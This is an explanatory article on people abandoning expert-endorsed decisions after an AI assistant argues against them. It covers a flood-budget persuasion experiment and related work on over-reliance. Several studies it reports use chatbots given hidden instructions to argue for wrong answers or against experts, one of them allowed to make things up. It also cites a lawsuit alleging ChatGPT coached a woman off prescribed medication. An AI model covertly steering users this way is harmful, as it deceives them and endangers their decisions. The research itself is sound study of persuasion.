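# Following an AI Assistant Against Expert Opinion: How Often People Switch, When, and Who

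## What it means to rely on an AI against expert opinion

A person relies on an AI against expert opinion when they accept a recommendation from human experts and then abandon it because an AI assistant argues against it. Psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers study this in experiments, as part of a larger literature on how people use advice from machines. Most of the assistants are chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and reply in ordinary language.

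*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested a typical case with 407 adults in the United Kingdom. In the scenario, a city plans a system of flood barriers. A group of experts finds risks in the project and recommends setting money aside for them, which leaves less for other public services. A member of the public reads the assessment and approves the budget. She then talks to a chatbot that argues that the experts have exaggerated the risks, and afterwards she has to decide again. Her first approval is an expert-endorsed judgement, which is a decision a person makes in line with expert recommendations before talking to the AI.

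### Reliance, trust and persuasion

Reliance means following an AI's advice in a decision, whether or not the advice is right. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. These are all behaviours, while trust is an attitude. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Yazan and colleagues divide it into competent trust, the belief that the assistant is honest and unbiased and has integrity, and emotional trust, which is feeling secure and comfortable relying on it. Persuasion is a change in attitude after a message, measured in the flood scenario as the fall in a person's confidence in the experts on a scale from 0 to 100.

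Suppose a homeowner books repairs because a surveyor tells him that a crack in his wall comes from moving foundations. A chatbot then argues that the crack comes only from shrinking plaster. If he cancels the repairs, he has relied on the chatbot, and if the foundations are in fact moving, he has over-relied on it. If he keeps the booking and the crack is harmless, he has under-relied on it.

He would be persuaded without relying on the chatbot if his confidence in the surveyor dropped from 80 to 55 but he kept the booking, because a collapsed wall would cost far more than an unnecessary repair. If his confidence stayed at 80 and he cancelled anyway, because he was short of money and the chatbot had given him a reason to wait, he would be relying on it without being persuaded. He might also think the chatbot is honest and feel comfortable consulting it, but still side with the surveyor, who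 has seen the wall.

People can rely on an AI they don't trust. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge who uses COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will offend again. The judge may distrust the program after a bad experience and still base a sentence on its score, either because there is no alternative or to pass on some of the responsibility.

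The size of the gap between people's attitudes and their behaviour depends partly on how they are measured. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more trust in an AI system and more willingness to rely on it followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing people's decisions.

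### Deciding twice

Cases from ordinary life rarely include a usable record of what the person intended to do before consulting the AI. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, reported on a family suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The suit alleges that the chatbot coached a woman to stop taking epilepsy medication her doctor had prescribed, and that she died. Even if a court accepts every allegation, a single case cannot show how often people act on such advice. It is also hard to establish afterwards what someone would have done without the chatbot.

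Experiments address this by having people decide twice. Participants study a problem and record a decision, then receive advice and either keep their answer or change it. Researchers call this a judge-advisor system, a name that goes back to work by Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley in 1995. The "judge" is the person making the decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately, and 20 of them used this design or a longer version of it.

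The first decision matters because we can only see advice influence people who initially disagreed with it. If someone already wanted to reject the budget and the chatbot argues for rejection, her final "no" doesn't show whether she relied on it. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) checked this with ten students before its main experiment. None changed an answer that the advice confirmed, so participants in the main experiment saw advice only when it contradicted their first answer.

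The switch rate builds this restriction into its denominator:

switch rate = (people who change their first decision to match the AI) ÷ (people whose first decision disagreed with the AI)

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) calls the same fraction the "switch fraction" but counts decisions instead of people, which suits experiments where each participant works through many cases.

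Simple agreement, by contrast, is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's. Suppose that, of 100 people, 70 initially approve the flood budget and 30 reject it. The chatbot argues for rejection. Afterwards, 35 of the 70 switch to rejecting the budget, and the 30 who initially rejected it still do. The switch rate is 35 out of 70, or 50%, while agreement is 65 out of 100, or 65%. If the chatbot had changed nobody's mind, the switch rate would have been zero, but agreement would still have been 30% because 30 people had already rejected the budget.

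The gap between agreeing with an AI and switching to its answer can be wide in real data. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants received advice from several AI systems at once. When the systems all gave the same answer, participants' final decisions on one task matched it 91% of the time, while the switch rate was 56%. On another task, agreement was 97% and the switch rate was 84%. Agreement was therefore similar on the two tasks, even though the switch rates differed by 28 percentage points.

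Some experiments don't record what people decided before they saw the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) handled such data by comparing the advised group with a separate group who had no AI. If 40% of the group without AI disagree with the AI's answer on a case, and only 10% of the advised group do, then three quarters of the possible shift toward the AI's answer has taken place. This is an estimate for the group and doesn't identify which individuals switched.

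A comparison group that decides twice without the AI is also useful because only it can show what share of people change their answer simply because they are asked again. The switch rate counts these people along with those the AI convinced.

Yes-or-no decisions suit the switch rate. For numerical estimates a person can move part of the way, and researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

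A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph and then showed them the figure of 163 pounds. Someone who first guessed 143 and then settled on 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds, a weight of 0.45. (Raees and Papangelis print this formula upside down in their appendix; the version here is the one that Logg and colleagues and Eckhardt and colleagues use.)

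### Which measures need a correct answer

The switch rate, agreement and the weight of advice all compare a person's decision with the advice. Over-reliance and under-reliance also compare the advice with the correct answer, so they only apply to questions that have one.

| Measure | What it records | Needs a correct answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | Changes of decision to match the AI, among people who first disagreed | No |
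| Agreement | All final decisions that match the AI | No |
| Weight of advice | How far an estimate moves towards the advice | No |
| Persuasion | Change in attitude, such as confidence in experts | No |
| Over-reliance | Following wrong advice | Yes |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting right advice | Yes |

When the correct answer is known, researchers can tell whether people were right to override an AI, as well as how often they did. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which the AI was right on 75% of trials, participants overrode its advice on 30.5% of all trials. They overrode correct advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%. As a group, they therefore both over-relied on the AI, following roughly three in five of its errors, and under-relied on it, rejecting more than a quarter of its correct answers.

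Researchers disagree about how to measure reliance on AI, even when the correct answer is known. The older approach counts anyone whose final decision matches wrong advice as over-relying, including people who held the same wrong view from the start. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a stricter test that includes only cases where the person and the AI first disagreed. It measures how often people who were wrong switched to the AI's right answer, and how often people who were right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. Raees and Papangelis found ten experiments using each approach and two using another, so "over-reliance" can mean different things in different papers.

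Many of the questions people bring to chatbots have no agreed answer. How much a city should set aside for flood risk depends partly on what else it wants to pay for, and Yazan and colleagues designed their scenario so that neither the experts nor the assistant had the correct answer. An experiment like this can show that people followed the AI, but not that they were wrong to do so.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

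Before chatbots, these experiments mostly used statistical formulas, and researchers first worried that people would ignore them. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people made forecasts, such as how well business students would do on their course. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own but in one study another participant's. The model was more accurate in every study, but people who had seen it make forecasts, including its errors, chose it less often than people who had not. They lost confidence in the model after it made fairly small mistakes, but mostly kept their confidence in the human after larger ones.

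Logg and colleagues pointed out that participants who had not seen the model err chose it more often than the human, so this finding does not show that people distrust algorithms in general, though later writers often cited it as proof that they do. Their own experiments found the opposite of aversion, which they named algorithm appreciation. In the photograph task, 202 people saw the same estimate of 163 pounds, credited either to an algorithm or to other people. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for other people. Someone starting from 143 pounds would have ended at 152 in the first case and 149 in the second. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did. Aversion and appreciation now mean giving advice less or more weight, respectively,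 because it comes from a machine.

### When the AI contradicts an expert

These founding studies compared a machine's judgement with the participant's own, or with that of other ordinary people. When an AI disagrees with experts, by contrast, the user has two outside sources and often no independent view to weigh them against. The woman who approved the flood budget had no risk estimate of her own and used the experts' estimate.

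People may be easier to sway when their first decision came from an expert's report. Logg and colleagues report that people normally shift only 30 to 35% of the way towards someone else's advice, and that researchers attribute this to attachment to one's own opinion. Someone who based their first decision on an expert's report has less of their own opinion to defend, so figures from ordinary advice-taking could understate how readily people will drop an expert-endorsed judgement.

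Checking the advice is also harder. The homeowner cannot dig up his foundations, and he may not know enough about walls to see which argument is weaker. Raees and Papangelis note that people who lack expertise in a task tend to rely more on AI advice, especially as the task grows more complex. The homeowner has to judge by indirect signs, such as the surveyor's qualifications or the coherence of the chatbot's explanation. The chatbot also has an advantage because it answers each follow-up question and the homeowner hears from it last, while the surveyor has written one report and left.

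There is also no settled rule for how much weight to give an expert's advice. Logg and colleagues explain that when advice comes from one randomly chosen person, the most accurate policy is generally to average it with one's own estimate, a weight of 0.5. Without a similar benchmark for doctors or engineers, they doubt that much can be concluded when people choose an algorithm's recommendation over a doctor's, or the reverse.

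A switch away from the experts is therefore hard to interpret by itself. The person may be deferring to the AI because it is an AI. She may have heard an argument that would have swayed her just as much if a neighbour had made it. Or she may still think more highly of experts than of chatbots, and have switched because the experts were not there to reply.

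## The flood-budget experiment: how many people left the experts' side

Yazan and colleagues set their flood scenario in Harborview, a fictional city where climate change will probably make flooding worse. The planned barriers, a system called StormShield, adjust automatically when sensors predict a sudden change in the water level.

Participants read the experts' assessment, said whether they would approve the recommended risk budget (yes or no), and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation on a slider from 0 to 100. After talking to the assistant, they answered both questions again.

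The researchers invented a city so that nobody would arrive with an opinion about it. They cite earlier work in which personalised messages persuaded people with weak or moderate opinions but not people with strong ones. With a real flood scheme, some participants would have been harder to persuade than others for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

The researchers also kept factual claims out of the experts' assessment and the assistant's counterarguments, which contain only opinions about the risks. Inaccurate claims can persuade people as well as accurate ones do, and the researchers wanted to isolate the way the assistant presented its case. As a result, participants couldn't check whether the assistant was wrong or the experts were right.

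### The assistant and its four versions

The researchers introduced the assistant to participants as a chatbot familiar with the project. It ran on GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, set to vary its wording as little as possible. The researchers wrote the counterarguments in advance and used the same ones for everyone. Each answer followed a template: one sentence answering the question, three bullet points of explanation, and a closing sentence encouraging the participant to re-evaluate the budget. Participants received a list of questions to ask and could add their own. They could move on only after they had asked every listed question and a set time had passed.

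The researchers instructed the assistant not to recommend a decision or openly disagree with the experts. Its position was still hard to miss, because it argued only that the experts had exaggerated the risks and ended its answers by inviting participants to reconsider the budget. It had no information about what each participant had decided, so it made the same case to people who had already rejected the budget as to people who had approved it. The researchers did not tell participants, before or after the conversation, that the assistant had instructions to take this side.

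They built four versions and assigned participants to them at random:

- The plain version used the template and nothing else.
- The warm version opened with one of three greetings that praised the question, such as "Great question", and added emojis.
- The tailored version announced that it would explain the answer through the participant's background. It then used analogies and terms from their job, studies or hobbies. A nurse, for instance, might have read about flood risk in terms of hospital triage.
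- The combined version was both warm and tailored.

Participants noticed the differences, rating the two warm versions 5.4 out of 7 for warmth and the other two 4.5. They rated the two tailored versions 5.6 for using their background and the others 3.9. But the two cues overlapped, because tailoring alone made the assistant seem somewhat warmer (4.7, against 4.2 for the plain version). Even the plain version scored just above the midpoint for warmth, so the experiment tests the effect of adding warmth to a chatbot that already seemed slightly warm.

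Yazan (2026) notes in *Contextualization and Reliance*, the public dataset from the experiment, that the researchers collected personal details only from people in the tailored versions and told them the assistant would use those details. Any effect of tailoring could therefore come partly from knowing about it in advance. The classification of tailoring that Yazan and colleagues follow treats telling people that a message is customised and framing it in a familiar context as separate techniques.

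### Who took part

The researchers recruited 429 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and paid them £9 an hour. They excluded anyone who failed more than two of the four attention checks, left questions unanswered, or finished unusually quickly or slowly. That left 407 people, 100 to 103 in each version. Their average age was 41 and 54% were women. The four groups did not differ significantly in age, sex, personality, self-reported AI literacy or how often they used chatbots.

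An earlier version of the paper also removed 27 people as statistical outliers, using a rule that most directly targeted those with unusually large changes in their confidence in the experts. Such a rule is risky in a study of persuasion because it can exclude the people the assistant affected most. The later analysis keeps them, which barely changes the main result. With them included, 57% of initial approvers switched, compared with 56% without them.

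### How many people switched

| Version | Approved at first | Of these, later rejected | Switch rate | Rejected at first | Of these, later approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 68 | 41 | 60.3% | 34 | 3 |
| Tailored | 72 | 39 | 54.2% | 31 | 2 |
| Warm | 73 | 42 | 57.5% | 29 | 5 |
| Warm and tailored | 78 | 44 | 56.4% | 22 | 1 |
| All | 291 | 166 | 57.0% | 116 | 11 |

Before the conversation, 291 of the 407 participants approved the budget. These are the people with an expert-endorsed judgement to give up, and 166 of them gave it up:

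166 ÷ 291 = 57.0%

With a sample of 291, the 95% interval for this figure (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) runs from about 51% to 63%. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that more than half of similar people would switch in the same set-up.

Another 116 people rejected the budget at first, and 11 of them (9.5%) approved it after the conversation, moving towards the experts even though the assistant had argued against them. They may have found the assistant's arguments weak, or they may have been unsure and would have changed their answer anyway if asked again. If the 166 initial approvers were equally changeable, about 28 of them would have switched without the assistant's persuasion. This is only a rough estimate, because no group in the experiment decided twice without talking to the assistant.

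Support for the budget more than halved, from 71.5% before the conversation to 33.4% after it. The final figure is 136 of 407 people, made up of 125 who approved the budget both times and 11 who switched to approving it.

Yazan and colleagues also report that between 38% and 44% of participants in each version moved from approval to rejection. These percentages are of all participants in the version, including those who did not initially approve. In the plain version, 41 people switched, which was 40% of its 102 participants and 60% of its 68 initial approvers.

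The choice of denominator changes which version looks most effective. The combined version ranks first as a share of all participants, with 44 switches among 100 people, and the plain version ranks third. But the combined version also started with the most approvers, 78% compared with 67% in the plain version, so more of its participants could switch. The plain version has the highest switch rate among initial approvers. Participants made their first decision before they interacted with the assistant, so it can't have caused the difference in starting points. The switch rate is better for comparing the versions because it adjusts for that chance difference from random assignment.

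### Confidence in the experts fell much less

Average confidence in the experts fell by 7.0 points (95% interval 4.7 to 9.3), from 67.3 to 60.2 on the 100-point scale. This fall is the experiment's measure of persuasion, and it looks small compared with the 38-point drop in approval. When two thirds of participants were rejecting the experts' budget, average confidence in the experts was still above the middle of the scale.

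The two numbers have different units, so they needn't match. A small change in confidence can reverse a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a participant approves the budget whenever her confidence is at least 57. If the assistant lowers her confidence from 60 to 53, a drop of only seven points, she switches from approving the budget to rejecting it.

That explains part of the gap but probably not all of it. If confidence ratings follow a bell curve and everyone approves above the same cut-off, a cut-off of 57 reproduces the 71.5% approval before the conversation. With the ratings from after the conversation, the same cut-off gives about 56% approval, but actual approval was 33%. On these crude assumptions, lower confidence accounts for about 16 of the 38 points. Participants would have had to raise their cut-off to about 70 to produce the rest.

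Participants may well have thought highly of the experts and still decided that this budget was too large, particularly when asked whether to approve it as it stood. The assistant's arguments were about the size of the risks, which gave participants a reason to reject the budget without thinking much less of the people who wrote it.

Participants also moved in opposite directions, which the average doesn't show. The standard deviation of their ratings rose from 18.1 points before the conversation to 23.4 after it. In the earlier sample of 380, a sizeable minority became more confident in the experts after talking with a critic of them. In the plain and combined versions, more than half of participants lowered their confidence in the experts and fewer than 30% raised it. In the other two versions, 42 to 44% lowered it and 34% raised it.

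### What warmth and tailoring did to confidence

| Version | Confidence before | Confidence after | Fall | 95% interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66.5 | 55.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 to 16.3 |
| Tailored | 67.3 | 62.9 | 4.4 | −0.2 to 9.0 |
| Warm | 66.6 | 62.6 | 4.0 | −0.6 to 8.6 |
| Warm and tailored | 68.7 | 60.5 | 8.2 | 3.5 to 12.9 |

The plain assistant persuaded people most. Adding either warmth or tailoring reduced the fall in confidence by more than half, to a level hard to distinguish from zero. Adding both reduced it much less.

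Statisticians call this a crossover interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature changes direction depending on whether another is present. Yazan and colleagues estimated it after adjusting for personality, self-reported AI literacy and chatbot use. Without tailoring, warmth reduced the fall in confidence by 7.7 points. With tailoring, warmth increased it by 4.0 points. The interaction is the difference between those two effects:

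4.0 − (−7.7) = 11.7 points

The 95% interval for the interaction runs from 2.3 to 21.1 points, so the data support an interaction but estimate its size imprecisely. The interaction accounts for about 1.5% of the variation that the other factors leave unexplained. If we average over the other cue, warmth and tailoring each appear to have almost no effect (reductions of 1.9 and 1.7 points), because the opposite effects cancel.

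According to the paper's summary, combining the cues "restored persuasiveness". That claim is slightly stronger than the individual comparisons support, because the combined version did not differ significantly from the plain version or from either single-cue version. The well-supported findings are that each cue alone made the assistant less persuasive and that their combined effect was not simply the sum of their separate effects.

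It's not clear why friendliness or a familiar analogy would make an assistant less persuasive. In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers suspected that these additions felt uncanny. People already find chatbots friendly, so extra praise and emojis may seem excessive, and explaining flood barriers through someone's hobby may seem out of place. The researchers also suggested that a personal reference seems more natural from an openly warm chatbot, which would explain why the combination did better than either cue alone. This is a guess, because they never asked participants whether the answers felt unnatural or manipulative.

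Another possibility is that a cooler assistant seems more capable. Yazan and colleagues cite *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* (Linne, Schäfer and Bohner, 2022), in which researchers showed people the same review of a shower foam but credited it to different social groups. Readers liked the product better when the review came from lawyers or career women, whom they saw as competent but cold, than when it came from housewives or disabled people, whom they saw as warm but less competent (an average of 3.5 versus 2.5 on a 7-point scale). In a second study, this advantage held when the researchers prompted readers to care about accuracy, but reversed when they prompted them to care about connection with others.

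Judging a flood budget is presumably closer to a search for accuracy, so the idea fits the plain assistant's success, but it fits the rest of the pattern less well. If warmth makes an assistant seem less capable, the combined version, which participants rated warmest, should have persuaded the fewest people. The experiment also can't test whether the plain version seemed more capable, because none of its questions about competent trust concerns ability.

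The versions also differed in length and readability. Tailored answers averaged about 119 words and untailored ones 98, and both warmth and tailoring made the answers easier to read by a standard formula based on word and sentence length. The effect of tailoring alone was no longer significant when the researchers added length or readability to their model, and the effect of warmth alone was no longer significant when they added readability. The interaction between warmth and tailoring remained significant in every version of the model. Because warmth and tailoring themselves changed the length and readability, the data can't separate their effects from those of the text differences. An experiment would need to match the answers on both length and readability to do that.

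### Whether the decisions differed between versions

The switch rates in the four versions ranged from 54 to 60%, and Yazan and colleagues found no significant difference between them. They conclude that participants deferred to the assistant in every condition. The phrase "reliance persists across conditions" means only that a majority of initial approvers switched in each version, a few minutes after talking to the assistant. The researchers did not ask them again a week later, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts. All four versions used the same model, arguments and city.

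The researchers also infer that confidence and decisions respond to different influences, because the cues detectably changed only one of them. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found a similar separation in two much larger experiments with 14,779 UK adults. AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. These conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

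Hackenburg and colleagues then compared 15 versions of the conversation and found almost no correlation (0.05) between how much a version changed attitudes and how many signatures it produced. For example, telling the model to supply information about the issue raised support for the petition almost three times as much as other instructions did, but increased signatures by about the same amount.

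This makes it more plausible that confidence and decisions could vary separately in Harborview too. The comparison is limited, though, because the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause and only needed prompting to act, whereas the flood-budget participants who switched had to reverse a decision they had just made. The correlation is also imprecise because it is based on only 15 versions, and values from about −0.5 to 0.5 would fit the data.

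The flood-budget experiment has the same problem in a more severe form, because each switch rate rests on only 68 to 78 people. Take the plain and tailored versions, where 60.3% of 68 people and 54.2% of 72 people switched. The difference is 6.1 percentage points, and its standard error, which measures how much it would vary from sample to sample, is:

√(0.603 × 0.397 ÷ 68 + 0.542 × 0.458 ÷ 72) = 0.083, or 8.3 points

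The 95% interval extends about 16 points (1.96 standard errors) on either side, so the true switch rate for the plain version could be anywhere from 10 points lower than the tailored version's to 22 points higher. If tailoring really did cut the switch rate by 10 points, an experiment of this size would produce a significant difference only about one time in five. Raising that to four times in five would require nearly 400 initial approvers in each version.

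Pooling the versions makes the comparisons somewhat more precise. Among initial approvers, 86 of 151 (57%) switched with the two warm versions, and 80 of 140 (57%) switched with the other two. The pooled rates were 55% for tailored assistants and 59% for untailored ones. Each comparison still has a margin of about 11 points either way, so a very large effect of warmth or tailoring on decisions is unlikely, but an effect large enough to matter in practice is still possible.

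The data also don't rule out that decisions followed the same crossover as confidence. Warmth lowered the switch rate by 2.8 points without tailoring and raised it by 2.2 points with tailoring, which is the same pattern on a smaller scale. The resulting interaction of 5 points has a margin of error of about 23 points either way. The cues might not affect decisions, or they might affect them in the same way as confidence, but the experiment was too small to show it.

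*Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* discusses the common mistake of reading a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that a conventional significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect, but never for it. One alternative he describes is an equivalence test, in which researchers decide in advance the largest difference they would ignore, then check whether the whole interval falls within that limit in either direction. If the limit were 10 points, the comparison between the plain and tailored versions would fail this test. Yazan and colleagues are careful not to claim that the cues had no effect, and write that neither changed reliance "detectably".

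None of this weakens the overall switch rate of 57%, which is based on all 291 people who initially approved the budget. Even in the version with the lowest rate, more than half of the initial approvers switched to rejecting the budget.

### Limits of a single invented city

The budget question has no correct answer, so Yazan and colleagues could not measure whether people relied on the assistant appropriately. The 166 people who switched may have been misled, or may have noticed a fair point about an overcautious budget.

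The stakes were also low, since no participant would lose a home to flooding or a local library to the risk budget. The researchers acknowledge that the unfamiliar scenario may have made people easier to influence than they would be in a familiar, high-stakes decision. If so, 57% is more likely to be too high than too low for a decision such as whether to have an operation. However, the assistant could not recommend a decision or openly contradict the experts, and it worked from a fixed set of arguments. A chatbot without those restrictions might persuade more people.

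All participants lived in one country and faced the same scenario. The warmth consisted of greetings, praise and emojis, which is less than people usually mean by the word. The researchers suggest that future experiments test empathy and responsiveness instead, and vary how much participants already know about the topic and how much they stand to lose.

The switch rate doesn't show why 166 people changed their decision, but the three possible explanations lead to different predictions. If people defer to AI too readily, they should also follow it when it is demonstrably wrong. If they respond to arguments regardless of who makes them, a person presenting the same case against the budget should persuade about as many people to switch. If they still side with human experts, they should favor the experts when comparing them directly with AI.

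## The view that people defer to AI too readily

On this view, people trust an AI's answers more than they should, as did many of those who rejected the flood budget. The flood budget had no correct answer, so the evidence comes from other researchers, who used questions with known answers and arranged for the AI to get them wrong. Their participants often followed the wrong advice, even when it cost them money, and were more confident in their answers than people who worked alone.

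### Advice against the evidence

Later work often starts from *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024), which reports an experiment in which participants' decisions affected their pay. The team's earlier conference abstract, *Overtrust in Algorithms* (2023), describes the planned experiment. Strangers play in pairs and change partners every round. One player starts with some money and either keeps it or hands all of it to the partner. If the money is handed over, it triples, and the partner either keeps it all or returns half.

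Suppose the player starts with £10. If the player hands it over, they get back £15 if the partner shares and nothing otherwise, so keeping the money is worse on average only if the chance of sharing is above two thirds. If the partner has shared in just one of five earlier rounds, keeping the £10 is clearly the better choice. In one round the player also receives advice, which the researchers attribute to either an expert or an AI language model.

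Klingbeil and colleagues found that merely knowing advice came from an AI led people to over-rely on it. Participants followed it even when it contradicted the information they had and their own assessment, often with poor results for themselves and third parties. *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (Voorter, 2026) reports that participants followed ChatGPT's advice more often than an expert's.

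Voorter's simplified version of the game found no difference between advice labelled as ChatGPT's and advice labelled as another participant's. This is weak evidence against the earlier result, because the study is a bachelor's thesis with 71 participants, nearly all students, when Voorter had calculated that 104 were needed. It also had no expert for comparison.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody can be sure what a stranger will do, so advice that looks bad may turn out well. The team treats being ready to follow counterintuitive advice as a sign of too much trust, but that is weaker evidence than showing that people followed a wrong answer.

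### Wrong answers to questions that have a right one

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) of the Wharton School gave people short reasoning problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. The answer is five cents, though ten cents comes to mind at once.

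In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot shown beside the problem. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some problems and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short explanation either way. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

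The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence. People working alone got 54% of the problems wrong, presumably often with the same tempting answer, so some of those who "followed" the chatbot would have made the error anyway. Accuracy is a better guide:

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

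Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. That average includes the 47% of problems on which participants never opened the chat. If the chatbot made no difference to those, the whole loss falls on the other 52.8%:

14.3 ÷ 0.528 = 27 points

For every 100 times people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave about 27 fewer correct answers than they would have without it. They didn't seem to notice, as their confidence averaged 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, even though about half its answers were wrong.

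Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in contrast to offloading, in which a person uses the AI but keeps reasoning. Across their three experiments, with 1,372 people, they count as surrender 73% of the consultations in which the chatbot was wrong. But their data don't show how people reached their answers, so someone who worked out the wrong answer herself and then saw the chatbot agree would be counted the same as someone who copied it without thinking.

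Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) removed that ambiguity in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by recording people's first answers. In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Each then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant or, in half the groups, read a one-line message giving its answer. The fifth was always the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The assistant argued for the wrong answer, and had been told to be as persuasive as it could and allowed to make things up.

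After the conversation, 42% of students gave up the correct answer. The researchers estimate that only about 3% would have changed by chance. Of the scored experiments, this one is closest to the flood budget, because people committed to a judgement and then talked to an assistant that opposed it. It also meets the stricter definition of over-reliance, because these students all began with the right answer.

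Some students evidently did defer to the AI, because the one-line message changed 17% of answers without giving any reasons. But conversation more than doubled that effect, so deference to AI as such can't explain most of the switching.

AI advice also seems to make people less willing to leave a question unanswered. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments in which they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Such details rarely appear in online text, and the language model used in the experiments got them wrong almost every time. Participants could always leave a question blank or say that they didn't know.

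| Experiment | Participants | "I don't know", no money at stake: without AI → with AI | "I don't know", money at stake: without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 314 | 36% → 6% | – |
| 1b: recorded AI answers, on request | 310 | 44% → 3% | – |
| 2: the same, with confidence ratings | 812 | 17% → 1% | 21% → 2% |
| 3: the same, with reminders of the stakes | 843 | 32% → 2% | 41% → 8% |
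| 4: AI answers shown automatically | 853 | 35% → 1% | 39% → 7% |

With no money at stake, participants without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and those with AI answered 9.2% correctly. So besides filling blanks with wrong answers, the advice prevented about two thirds of the right answers participants would otherwise have given. Yet participants with AI reported an average confidence of 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for those without it.

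### What money and feedback change

Participants may copy a chatbot's answer to a film question because they don't care whether it is right. If so, rewarding accuracy should solve the problem. Shaw and Nave tested 450 people, giving half of them both 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and immediate feedback on whether they were right.

These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had not just become more suspicious of all its answers.

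After wrong advice, accuracy was 30.7% in the ordinary group and 45.5% in the motivated group. On a problem people solved without the chatbot, it was 42.4% and 64.2%. Wrong advice thus left people 12 points below their unaided level in the ordinary group and 19 points below it in the motivated group. The difference between those gaps is within the margin of error, but these figures give no evidence that motivation reduced the harm from wrong advice.

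Because Shaw and Nave changed rewards and feedback together, their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Marcoccia and colleagues tested payment without feedback. They paid 10 cents for a right answer, deducted 10 cents for a wrong one and paid nothing for a blank. In their third experiment, this reduced requests for AI advice from an average of 5.3 out of six questions to 4.5, and raised correct answers from 11% to 16%. Some of the gain may have come from participants looking up answers elsewhere, which the researchers did not record.

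The remaining deference cost participants money. With money at stake and AI available, they got 16% of questions right and 76% wrong, and left 8% blank. That works out to an average loss of 6 cents a question, or 36 cents over the six questions, whereas leaving them all blank would have cost nothing. Participants without AI lost about 3 cents in total.

Feedback without money had a larger effect in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues. Before the final conversation, the assistant had been either right four times out of four or wrong four times out of four. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. These are the shares who then gave up an answer they had been confidently right about:

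| | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Students who learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students who did not | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the answers followed a reliable assistant three times as often as an unreliable one. Those who never learned them did not follow the unreliable assistant significantly less often (38% versus 48%), even after it had given four wrong arguments in a row.

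The 67% is also weaker evidence of excessive deference than it looks. The assistant had corrected two of each student's confident mistakes and had not yet been wrong, so it was reasonable to follow it a fifth time, even though it turned out to be wrong.

Even with feedback, people sometimes followed an assistant with a bad record. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the last question was one each student felt unsure about, and 61% sided with an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row. About 40% would have done so by chance, because unsure people often change their answers anyway.

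Telling people how accurate an AI is can work as well as letting them find out for themselves. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, asked people to spot lies in transcripts from a game show. Those with a poor AI adviser did worse than they would have alone, but their performance recovered once the researchers disclosed the AI's real accuracy.

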